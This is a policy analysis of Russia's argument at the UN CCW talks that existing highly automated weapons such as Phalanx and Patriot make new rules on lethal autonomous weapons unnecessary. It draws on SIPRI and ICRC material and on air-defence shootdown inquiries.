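# Russia's argument at the UN weapons talks that existing automated weapons make new rules unnecessary

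## What were the Geneva talks about, and which automated weapons were already in service?

Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly, weapons that find and attack targets without a person directing them. Governments still dispute the exact definition. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Many participating states want the talks to produce new rules, but Russia does not. In working papers from 2017 to 2019, Russia argued that armed forces already use highly automated weapons, that these weapons comply with the laws of war because of their automation, and that existing law therefore needs no additions. In the 2018 and 2019 papers, it refers to highly automated systems in general and never mentions air defence. Others have supplied that example, a natural one because automatic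 air-defence weapons are old and widespread.

### A treaty that works by consensus

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which states join separately. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. By July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, any of which may propose a further protocol. The protocol on blinding lasers matters most for the talks on LAWS because states adopted that ban in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon.

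After three years of informal meetings on LAWS, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at a review conference in December 2016 to examine the subject further. Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, list the group's tasks, including the characteristics of LAWS, a working definition and the application of international law. The UN cancelled the first session for lack of money because some states had not paid their contributions, and the group met only once in 2017, for five days in November.

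The group works by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. Disarmament negotiations under the UN have traditionally sought consensus, whatever their formal decision rules (Prizeman, 2026). The GGE's mandate is to formulate "by consensus" the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which leaves open whether the result would be binding.

A single government can therefore stop the rest. Davis and Verbruggen recount that in 2017 most states wanted to start work on legal or political responses, while a small number, most notably the United States and Russia, thought it too early. The group agreed to keep talking. *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (Acheson, 2022) describes a meeting of the parties in November 2022 at which Russia alone overrode the great majority. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*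 (Varella, 2024) reports that two years later Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if the others accepted limits on observers, so the parties met informally instead. Both accounts come from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign group with no sympathy for Russia's position, but the consensus rule itself gives any state this power. A state that opposes new law can prevail in this forum without persuading anyone, as long as it has a ground for withholding consent.

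### The law that already applies

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. They fall, like every other weapon, under international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules that govern how wars are fought, and three of those rules come up constantly in the talks:

- **Distinction** obliges attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones. A ship's crew may shoot down an attacking bomber but not an airliner.
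- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive beside the military advantage. A commander may not flatten an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper.
- **Precautions in attack** include a duty to call an attack off when the facts change. If a column of trucks turns out to carry refugees, the pilot must break away.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules and takes part in the talks, discussed them in a background paper for a March 2016 meeting of experts, included in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). The ICRC stressed that the legal duties fall on the people who plan an attack and decide on it, not on the weapon. It is uncertain whether people can meet these duties in advance, when they design the weapon and switch it on, if the weapon itself then picks the target. The ICRC had serious doubts that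 autonomous weapons could comply with the rules outside "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". This gives some support to Russia's side, because many of the automated weapons in service work in such conditions.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, provides a further safeguard. Before a new weapon reaches the field, each party must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A navy that wants a new homing torpedo, for example, has to find out whether crews could use it without sinking hospital ships. John Stroud-Turp, a British officer at the ICRC meeting, said that only about 25 states were known to conduct formal reviews. He still considered them the right way to regulate weapons of every kind and warned against additional regulation, so Russia was not alone in trusting existing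 law. The 2016 review conference urged states without such reviews to begin them, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

States in the GGE did not agree that reviews are enough. The ICRC said reviews are difficult in practice because a reviewer has to foresee what the weapon will do, and there are no standard methods for testing autonomous functions. It said the task gets harder as the weapon gains freedom to move and to choose.

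### An engagement, step by step

The Phalanx, an American gun that protects ships against missiles, shows what "highly automated" means in practice. It is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun, used against whatever gets past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), production began in 1978 and the gun was first installed in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. The most detailed public account of how such a gun works is in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

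A commander decides when to activate the gun. From then on, its radar sends out radio signals and detects objects by their echoes, and its computer tracks each object and projects its path. The computer classifies an object as a target if it passes three tests: it is coming closer, it would hit the ship if it kept to its path, and its speed lies between lower and upper limits that the crew can adjust by hand. An object that fails any test is not a target, even if it is hostile. Larger missile-defence systems often carry equipment that interrogates an aircraft to learn whether it is friendly, but close-in guns seldom do.

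When there are several threats, the Phalanx gun generally fires at the most imminent one first. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute, which would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about twenty seconds. It also automatically assesses whether it has destroyed the target. An older U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists ceasing fire as an automatic function too.

The ICRC calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon. It uses "selecting" to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. For the Phalanx, selecting covers everything from the first radar echo to the choice of the nearest missile, and attacking is firing the burst. The Phalanx can perform both functions without human help.

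People set the gun's limits, activate it and can stop it. Whether they also approve each firing depends on the mode. SIPRI found two modes in air-defence systems generally. In "human in the loop" mode, the system fires only if an operator consents. In "human on the loop" mode, it fires by itself within its set parameters while an operator watches and can abort. SIPRI assumed that close-in guns normally run in the second mode, because they are the last defence and have little time to respond, but it found too little public information on the rules of engagement to be sure. Newer versions of the Phalanx have control stations where operators can look at a target and identify it before the gun engages, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX.

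It is hard to establish how much the power to abort helps in practice. At the ICRC meeting, Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff presented C-RAM, a system built around a land-based Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. Participants asked whether such weapons are too fast for a person to intervene. The recorded answer was that C-RAM operated only for limited periods, which reduces the risk but does not settle whether anyone could react in time. Its other safeguards look more solid. The military constantly updates the C-RAM computer with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, the computer works out zones in which it may fire, and the shells destroy themselves if they miss. Human supervision can also fail, as it did when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

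### How many such weapons there are

Engineers at Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. The oldest model still in use at the time of SIPRI's survey was the Soviet S-75 Dvina missile system of 1957. SIPRI found automatic air-defence systems in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. The United States had produced eleven systems and Russia eight. The ICRC gives a much lower figure, at least 30 states, for missile- and rocket-defence weapons. The counts probably differ because the ICRC was describing weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, while SIPRI's map also includes "semi-automatic" systems.

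Air defence is one part of a larger inventory. As of April 2017 SIPRI had recorded 381 military systems with some autonomous function, from navigation to refuelling, and 154 of them used autonomy in targeting. Those 154 break down as follows:

| Role of automation in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Helps operators, who decide whether to fire | 50 |
| Helps operators; unclear whether it can also fire by itself | 31 |
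| Can engage without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Surveillance systems, almost all unarmed | 24 |

The 49 weapons are the ones relevant to Russia's argument. Most of them protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, generally under an operator's supervision. SIPRI was hesitant to call their software "autonomous". The software matches a radar or heat signature against a stored template, a principle that has not changed since the 1970s. It cannot learn new targets in the field or judge whether civilians are nearby.

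Active protection systems for tanks leave people the least time to intervene. They detect an incoming rocket or missile and shoot it down at close range. SIPRI counted 17 models, seven of them in use, and found that every one carries out the whole sequence by itself. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react is too slow to stop a typical anti-tank missile fired from less than 400 metres. People inside the vehicle can switch the system off, but they cannot approve individual shots. The first operational system, the Russian Drozd, covered only a 60-degree arc in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret to cover other directions.

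Sentry guns are rarer and more troubling, because they are aimed at people. SIPRI found three models, one Israeli and two South Korean. Their sensors detect people by heat and movement and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The South Korean Super aEgis II can fire without supervision, though its maker said every customer had set it to wait for an operator. Some munitions also choose among targets after launch. The British Brimstone missile can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles, and the Israeli Harpy circles until it finds a radar to strike. The ICRC lists the PMK-2, a sea mine used by Russia and China that releases a torpedo when it detects a ship. The mines that a German naval officer described at the ICRC meeting could not receive communications once they were in place.

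Russia's inventory at the time also included the Kashtan, a ship's gun and missile system comparable to the Phalanx, and Arena, a tank-protection system that succeeded Drozd. Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian policy institute, told the same meeting that Russia classed highly automated missiles, torpedoes and active-protection weapons as automatic, not autonomous. The defence ministry's online encyclopaedia had no entry for autonomous weapons. It did have one for "combat robot", and the third and most advanced generation of these, with elements of artificial intelligence, existed only as laboratory models. Kozyulin inferred that the Russian military would reserve the word "autonomous" for that generation. He spoke as an independent expert, but Russia's papers, the first of which came a year later, relied on the same distinction.

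### Two ways to define an autonomous weapon

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It applies this definition both to weapons that their owners call "highly automated" and to "fully autonomous" ones because, in its view, both raise the same questions about lawful use, responsibility and ethics. The Phalanx meets the definition even when a captain insists on approving every shot, because the definition depends on what the weapon can do.

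The rival approach defines an autonomous weapon as one with no operator. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, described one such category, "human-out-of-the-loop" weapons, which select targets and deliver force with no human input or interaction. Russia's definition also requires the absence of an operator. The Phalanx does not meet that standard, because a commander activates it, the crew sets its limits, and an operator watches and can stop it.

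Some participants at the ICRC's meeting objected that the critical-functions test is too broad a basis for regulation because it covers weapons that states regard as lawful. The ICRC replied that its definition implied no prohibition, and that studying accepted weapons would show which constraints keep them lawful. The operator test, by contrast, may cover almost no weapons. In a passage quoted by SIPRI, an advisory board of the US Defense Department concluded in 2012 that "all systems are supervised by humans to some degree". That claim is harder to defend for a sea mine that nobody can call back, although a person did decide to lay it.

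The three speakers who opened the ICRC meeting agreed that no clear technical boundary separates automated from autonomous weapons. One of them, Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College, called the attempt to draw one futile and proposed asking instead whether a person can still reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with the law. When the GGE met in November 2017, its chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, tried to keep the discussion away from definitions. Davis and Verbruggen report that states discussed them anyway and disagreed over whether a definition should cover weapons already deployed and whether it should cover defensive ones.

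## What did Russia's papers of 2017 to 2019 argue?

In three working papers, dated November 2017, April 2018 and March 2019, Russia argued for a definition of autonomous weapons that excluded weapons already deployed. It first stressed that autonomous weapons did not exist yet, then, in the 2018 and 2019 papers, how well existing automated weapons perform.

### November 2017: no working samples

Russia submitted its first paper on 10 November 2017, three days before the GGE's opening session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.8. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counts nine states that sent papers for the session, including Russia and the United States, which both did so for the first time.

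In a passage quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, Russia wrote that the main problem in the discussion was "the lack of working samples". It added that civilian and military developers use the same technologies, so the UN talks on LAWS could end up restricting civilian technology. Russia accepted that states had agreed preventive bans on other weapons. But according to Thubron's fuller quotation in *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*, it denied that these precedents supported restrictions on LAWS, a "far more complex and wide class of weapons" that people so far understood only roughly.

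Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that it was "a bit incongruous" for Russia to say that states should not discuss these weapons because they did not exist, while Russian companies seemed to be racing to develop them. Other people at the session pointed to Kalashnikov, which was marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing. Marketing is weak evidence that a weapon works, but it suggests that such weapons were closer than Russia implied. Sam Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the Center for Naval Analyses, offered a milder reading, that the Russians themselves were unsure how AI-driven robots would function in battle.

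In August 2018 The Moscow Times (2018), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reported that Russia saw no need to adapt the law to weapons that "do not exist yet". The absence of such weapons is a reason to wait until somebody builds one, but Russia's conclusion is stronger and harder to defend. If nobody knows what the weapons will do, it is also unknown whether present law can deal with them.

Russia's delegates made a different argument during the session itself. On 15 November, according to Acheson (2017) in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, they rejected the ICRC's approach of defining autonomous weapons by their critical functions. They said that machines already did targeting better than people, so a definition based on targeting would suggest that states wanted to give the job back to people, which Russia was not sure it wanted to do.

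### April 2018: existing weapons are not LAWS

Russia developed the point five months later in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), which begins by complaining about "speculative discussions divorced from reality". Some states counted automated weapons already in use as LAWS, while others thought LAWS did not exist yet. Russia proposed that the GGE discuss only what future LAWS with "advanced" artificial intelligence could be.

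Russia made its central claim in paragraph 9, writing that existing military systems with a high degree of automation or autonomy are not LAWS. It argued that automation lets these systems operate in fast-changing combat and in various environments, often more efficiently than people can. It also argued that they are selective enough and "as a result" comply with IHL, so states should keep them.

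Russia offered one example of greater accuracy, the difference between unguided and guided bombs and missiles aimed at the same target. This supports less than Russia needed, because with a typical guided bomb, a person picks the target and the guidance system gets the bomb there. The example shows that machines can improve aim, which few people dispute, but it doesn't show whether they should choose targets.

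In paragraph 10, Russia named drones as a type of existing system that the talks on LAWS should not discuss. In paragraph 11, it objected to the critical-functions definition because it would cover highly automated weapons that armed forces already have, and would signal that only people should perform functions that machines sometimes perform better. Russia added that people stay in control even when a machine identifies the target and gives the command to fire, because people set those functions through algorithms. It also said that the officer who orders the weapon's use is responsible for it, and that commanders must assess the danger to civilians beforehand.

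Russia said that people must keep control over the machine, but it doubted that anyone could devise criteria for how "significant" that control had to be. It wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods of control.

### March 2019: existing law is enough

The third paper, Russia's *Потенциальные возможности и ограничения военного применения смертоносных автономных систем вооружений* (2019), covers the potential and limits of LAWS in military use. In paragraph 4, Russia repeated its argument that automation makes existing systems selective and accurate, and "therefore" compliant with IHL. It concluded that states should not put these systems into a "special" category that needs immediate restrictions or bans.

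The next four paragraphs add the legal case:

- **Definition (paragraph 5).** The GGE should discuss only fully autonomous systems, meaning unmanned equipment, other than munitions, that carries out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Drones are highly automated systems and fall outside.
- **Law (paragraph 6).** Existing restrictions fully apply to highly automated weapons and need no modernising or adapting. Indiscriminate and disproportionate use is already unacceptable, and the person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use the weapon.
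- **Control (paragraph 7).** An operator or a higher-level control system must be able to intervene, including by switching the weapon off. The forms and methods of control remain up to each state.
- **Reviews (paragraph 8).** Russia carries out its duties under Article 36 and sees no need for a universal, mandatory review mechanism. It would rather see more states join Additional Protocol I and drop their reservations to it.

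Russia came closest to mentioning air defence in its 2019 paper, which lists guarding nuclear power plants, dams and bridges among the possible uses of future LAWS. The paper also says that presentations at the GGE's August 2018 session "vividly demonstrated" the value of highly automated weapons in defence, counter-terrorism and mine clearance, but it does not name the weapons. Acheson's summary of the delegates' remarks in November 2017 contains no air-defence example either.

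### The argument in steps

Russia never set its case out as a chain of premises. Reconstructed from the papers of 2018 and 2019, it goes roughly like this:

1. Armed forces already use highly automated weapons.
2. Automation makes these weapons selective and accurate, often more so than a human operator could be.
3. Weapons that are selective and accurate comply with IHL.
4. A definition of LAWS by critical functions would cover these weapons and invite states to restrict them.
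5. Therefore the talks should leave existing weapons out. (Scope)
6. IHL already restricts the use of every weapon, and would restrict LAWS too.
7. People decide when to use a weapon and can intervene, and each state reviews its own new weapons.
8. Therefore existing law is enough. (Sufficiency)

The third premise is too simple. Accuracy helps an attacker comply with the principle of distinction, but a missile strike on the right building is still unlawful if the commander expected excessive civilian deaths. Russia partly conceded this in 2018 when it gave commanders the task of weighing the danger to civilians. On that account, lawful use depends on the commander's judgment as well as the weapon's precision.

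The conclusions about scope and sufficiency are also independent. A government could exempt every weapon now in service and still want rules for future ones. France and Germany came close to this position in 2017. According to Acheson, they agreed with Russia that only future systems should count as LAWS but proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct.

The United States also concluded that existing IHL was sufficient. Its *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), dated two weeks after the Russian paper, likewise describes that law as a comprehensive framework. Unlike the Russian paper, it argues openly from weapons in service, which it treats as examples of autonomy. In one case, a commander switches on an active protection system without knowing which projectiles it will have to stop. In another, a commander lays anti-tank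 mines without knowing which tanks will come.

The American paper argued that such use can be lawful, provided the weapon reliably picks out the right targets and the commander judges that the risk to civilians is not excessive. Useful precautions include shells that destroy themselves in flight, warnings to civilian aircraft and monitoring of the weapon while it is on. A weapon would be unlawful if tests showed that it hit civilian objects at random. Russia, by contrast, declared that existing systems as a class comply with the law. The American position is easier to check, because anyone can ask whether a given weapon meets the conditions.

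### Where the argument conflicts with itself

Russia's claim that highly automated weapons are not LAWS weakens its argument that new rules are unnecessary. If these weapons are not LAWS, their good record is not evidence about LAWS. If LAWS would work in much the same way, the record is relevant, but then the GGE has good reason to study the existing weapons that Russia wanted to keep off the agenda.

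In its 2019 paper, Russia did not consistently distinguish highly automated weapons from lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It praised highly automated weapons in the opening paragraph, then credited "potential LAWS" with the same advantages in the next. Russia began paragraph 6 by stating that the law's restrictions fully apply to highly automated weapons. However, the first two restrictions it then listed are about the use of LAWS, which it had just defined as different from highly automated weapons.

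Russia could defend a narrower argument from the record of existing weapons, though it did not put it this way. If a critic claims that letting a machine select and attack a target is always unlawful, one weapon in service that does so lawfully would refute the claim, whatever the weapon is called. That is a fair point against a ban based only on these critical functions, but it does not show that existing law can handle every weapon that has them.

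Russia's 2018 paper quoted the Russian defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers unmanned equipment that works autonomously, "under remote control by an operator", or both. This definition includes an armed drone flown by a pilot on the ground, although Russia wanted drones left out of the talks. The inconsistency is awkward but does not defeat Russia's argument, because Russia quoted the definition as an example of national practice and did not propose it for LAWS. By 2019 the definition no longer included remote control and allowed the operator no involvement at all.

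The 2019 definition is difficult to reconcile with Russia's demand, two paragraphs later, that an operator be able to intervene. The two are consistent if the ability to intervene does not count as involvement, but then a Phalanx gun in automatic mode would seem to be a LAWS, since its operator only watches. Russia could answer that switching the gun on and setting its limits count as involvement. Almost nothing would then qualify as a LAWS, because Russia also held that a person always decides whether and how to use the weapon. A definition that excludes the Phalanx but includes some future weapon would have to specify how much operator involvement keeps a weapon from being a LAWS. Russia had dismissed attempts to set such standards as impractical.

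Both definitions exclude munitions, including some of the weapons that most clearly choose their own targets, such as the radar-hunting Harpy. The 2018 paper also specifically excludes unguided munitions, munitions that a person steers by laser or wire, and mines. It does not list munitions that steer themselves, but the general exclusion covers them. Russia did not explain why a weapon should be excluded because it destroys itself in the attack.

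### Russia's best reply

Russia can defend the sufficiency of existing law without appealing to existing weapons. IHL governs the use of any weapon, old or new, and binds the people who use it. Anyone who wants additional rules should therefore identify something harmful that existing rules don't forbid. Russia came close to this argument in its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), where it wrote that IHL restrictions apply to "all types of weapons without exception" and called existing regulation sufficient.

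This is a serious reply, and it avoids the problem about evidence. But whether the law applies is a separate question from whether it is enough. Acheson records that in 2017 every state in the discussion accepted that IHL covers autonomous weapons. They still disagreed about new rules. Turkey opposed a ban but was willing to study whether existing law was sufficient. Ivanov and Korzhenyak (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Law*, draw the same distinction, although they side with Russia. They teach at the Russian Foreign Ministry's university and wrote the article with a ministry official.

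The article also concedes that Article 36 gives "extremely limited opportunities" to prevent the creation of new weapons and requires no reporting. It adds that the United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I. Russia's argument that existing law is sufficient relies on Article 36 reviews and on forms of human control that each state chooses for itself. Outsiders cannot easily check either, so they have to take much of that argument on trust.

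Bendett linked Russia's resistance to outside rules to its broader foreign policy. He told Defense One that in many international forums, Russia presents the freedom of sovereign nations to choose their own course as a basis for a better world order than one led by the United States. This motive helps explain why Russia could insist on human control and still refuse a common standard for it. It also suggests that better evidence of a legal gap might not have changed Russia's position, though it does not make Russia's argument wrong.

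### The same words in later years

Russia has hardly changed the text since. In its 2021 paper, it again objected to a "special" category, this time for military and dual-use systems with a high degree of autonomy. It opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium, and considered it premature even to discuss rules of conduct. Yet a treaty could impose limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration of use and area, and Russia acknowledged that such limits could make LAWS more predictable and so help users comply with IHL.

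In 2024 the Russian Federation sent the UN Secretary-General a submission that repeats the 2019 passage on existing systems almost word for word, along with the definition that rules out any operator involvement. However, the submission's measures for reducing risk include continuous monitoring by an operator who can end the mission in an emergency. In 2019 Russia "presumed" that potential LAWS could outperform a human operator. By 2024 it called this "common knowledge", but it did not name a LAWS that had done so. Russia's paper for the CCW parties' meeting that November (Russian Federation, 2024) again describes the law as fully applicable and in no need of adapting.

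A year later Russia reused the passage in a submission on military artificial intelligence in general. It was now arguing against new restrictions on any weapon or military equipment that uses AI, and it supported this with the claim that automation makes existing systems selective, accurate and therefore lawful. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, published in April 2026, found no sign that Russia was softening its position.

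## Does the record of automated weapons support Russia's conclusion?

Russia asserts in its papers that automation makes weapons selective, but its only evidence is a comparison with guided bombs. Others cite air defence as an example. Air defence systems have a long combat record and have been the subject of several official inquiries, so they are a good test of the claim. They have performed well against incoming missiles, but much less well when friendly or civilian aircraft are in the same airspace.

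During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine ballistic missiles threatened areas protected by Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence system, and Patriot crews engaged all nine. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success, and the missiles caused no coalition casualties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports that speakers at its 2016 meeting described similar results for other systems. They said that Israel's Iron Dome had intercepted almost 90 per cent of its targets, though it sometimes mistook friendly aircraft for threats, and that C-RAM had gone 11 years without a reported case of collateral damage.

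Claims like these need independent checks. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) notes that official statistics for the 1991 Gulf War credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles launched at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those launched at Israel. A congressional report put the real figure below 9 per cent.

### What went wrong in the shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because the aircraft's descent towards its base matched the flight profile programmed for such missiles. The screen showed a missile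 coming straight at the battery. The system also sent a signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly, and received no answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement.

The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and it lacked a full view of the airspace because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

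Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Bode and Watts write that American forces used Patriot in automatic mode in that war, which means it could fire without further human action once an operator had put it in "ready" status. The British inquiry nevertheless describes firing on the Tornado as the crew's decision. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and recommended more operator oversight and control.

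Patriot's record looks much worse per engagement than per sortie. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000. But it made only eleven engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare error made friendly aircraft a large share of Patriot's targets. A weapon's selectivity therefore depends on what else is in the air, and Russia's claim that automated systems are selective as a class does not account for this.

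Human error played a larger part when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. Operators mistook it for an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), as quoted by Bode and Watts, Aegis "performed as designed". It could not determine an aircraft's type, so people had to judge that themselves. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data but held fire because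 the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

This partly supports Russia's argument. The crew got the altitude wrong even though Aegis had it right, and investigators thought stress had probably contributed significantly to the error. But the way Aegis presented its data may have misled the crew. It had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked it up would have found an aircraft that was descending. The Navy later redesigned the displays.

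The evidence on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is poorer. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian unit fired two missiles from a Russian-made Tor-M1 system at the airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian forces were on high alert because Iran had just attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran blamed human error, saying the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Nobody has established publicly whether the Tor was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think manual mode more likely, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to meet the computer's criteria for one. If so, the operator made the mistake largely on his own, but this account relies heavily on statements by the government responsible.

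In a more recent case, which caused no deaths, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 and nearly hit another. It had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The carrier group had been under attack and had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The causes the U.S. Navy gave were failings of people and organisation, not software: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group.

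Russia could reply that none of these accidents proves a violation of IHL. The rule of distinction protects civilians, and three of the aircraft were military. Even an attack on an airliner may be a mistake rather than a crime if the attackers took every feasible precaution and honestly believed they had a military target. The reply is sound, but it depends on the precautions that people took, whereas Russia's papers credit the automation.

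### What remains for the operator to do

Russia's papers also rely on the operator's ability to intervene. Bode and Watts examined how well operators can do this in practice. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems, used by at least sixty states, and studied five shootdowns: the two Patriot cases, the two airliners described above, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. They concluded that human control over individual targeting decisions had in some situations become "meaningless".

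One reason is how little time people have to intervene. Several close-in weapons, including the Russian Kashtan-M and Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The larger Russian S-400 takes nine or ten. Few people can weigh an attack in that time, let alone find a reason to stop it.

The other is the operator's understanding of the system. Automation turns operators into monitors, who have little to do until something unusual happens and must then second-guess a process they no longer practise. The US Army had known before 2003 that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but it treated this as a software problem and did not make the weakness clear to crews. It had also cut their training and experience because it trusted the automation. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just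 out of training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skills in tracking aircraft.

Bode and Watts use this to argue against treating air defence as a reassuring precedent. They say that armed forces, by operating these weapons for decades, have come to accept a minimal human role as normal without ever debating it. A treaty requiring "meaningful" human control could then endorse whatever armies already do. They cite a US law that requires an "affirmative human decision", a phrase nobody has defined, before a missile-defence system uses lethal force. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, says that in practice the law requires little more than "a warm body" at the console. Hawley's 2017 essay for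 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) lists Patriot among the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

The study is better evidence of how control fails than of how often it fails. It covers selected prominent failures and does not compare them with the many occasions when operators correctly held fire. The six-second figure also fits the accidents poorly, since the Patriot crew had a minute and the Vincennes crew had four. The weapons with the shortest reaction times mostly shoot at missiles, so a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

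Their proposal would also apply to weapons now in service. Bode and Watts want the law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation around them and can scrutinise the machine's choice. The operator of a Phalanx gun in automatic mode would struggle to do the last of these. Russia's fear that new rules would affect existing weapons is therefore reasonable, at least for this proposal. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty, has been more lenient. It wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control because they work within tight parameters, target munitions and allow a human override.

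A defender of Russia's position could also argue that people can control a weapon without a human at the console. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, for example when defending a ship at superhuman speeds. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* points to earlier stages, when designers build the weapon and planners decide where to send it. Russia's 2018 paper likewise held that people control a weapon through the algorithms they write. This is persuasive for a gun that must stop a missile in seconds. But people also wrote the criteria that caused a Tornado to be classified as a missile, and the crew who had to act on that classification had no good way of spotting the mistake.

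### Limits that no treaty requires

Even a perfect safety record would not show that existing law is enough, because something other than the law may have kept the weapons safe. This is the Red Cross's main reply. At its 2016 meeting, one speaker said that highly automated weapons had remained predictable because their users restricted what they did and where they operated. For example, a Phalanx attacks fast objects near its ship that are heading toward it, while the crew keeps it switched on and monitors it.

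The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper for the GGE, explains why such restrictions matter. It distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (whether its user can tell how it will perform in a particular circumstance). A weapon that rarely breaks down may still attack something its user did not expect, because its surroundings trigger the attack. Limiting its task, its environment, and the time and area in which it operates reduces such surprises. Supervision also helps, but only if the operator understands the situation and has enough time and a working means to stop the weapon. The ICRC therefore wanted states to agree on limits to autonomy and on the type and degree of human control required.

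Russia could answer that armed forces adopted these limits without a treaty, which suggests that existing law and military self-interest are enough. In November 2017 a British officer, Alan Brown, told the GGE that soldiers would never want to use an unpredictable weapon. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US Army began requiring Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from air force controllers before engaging.

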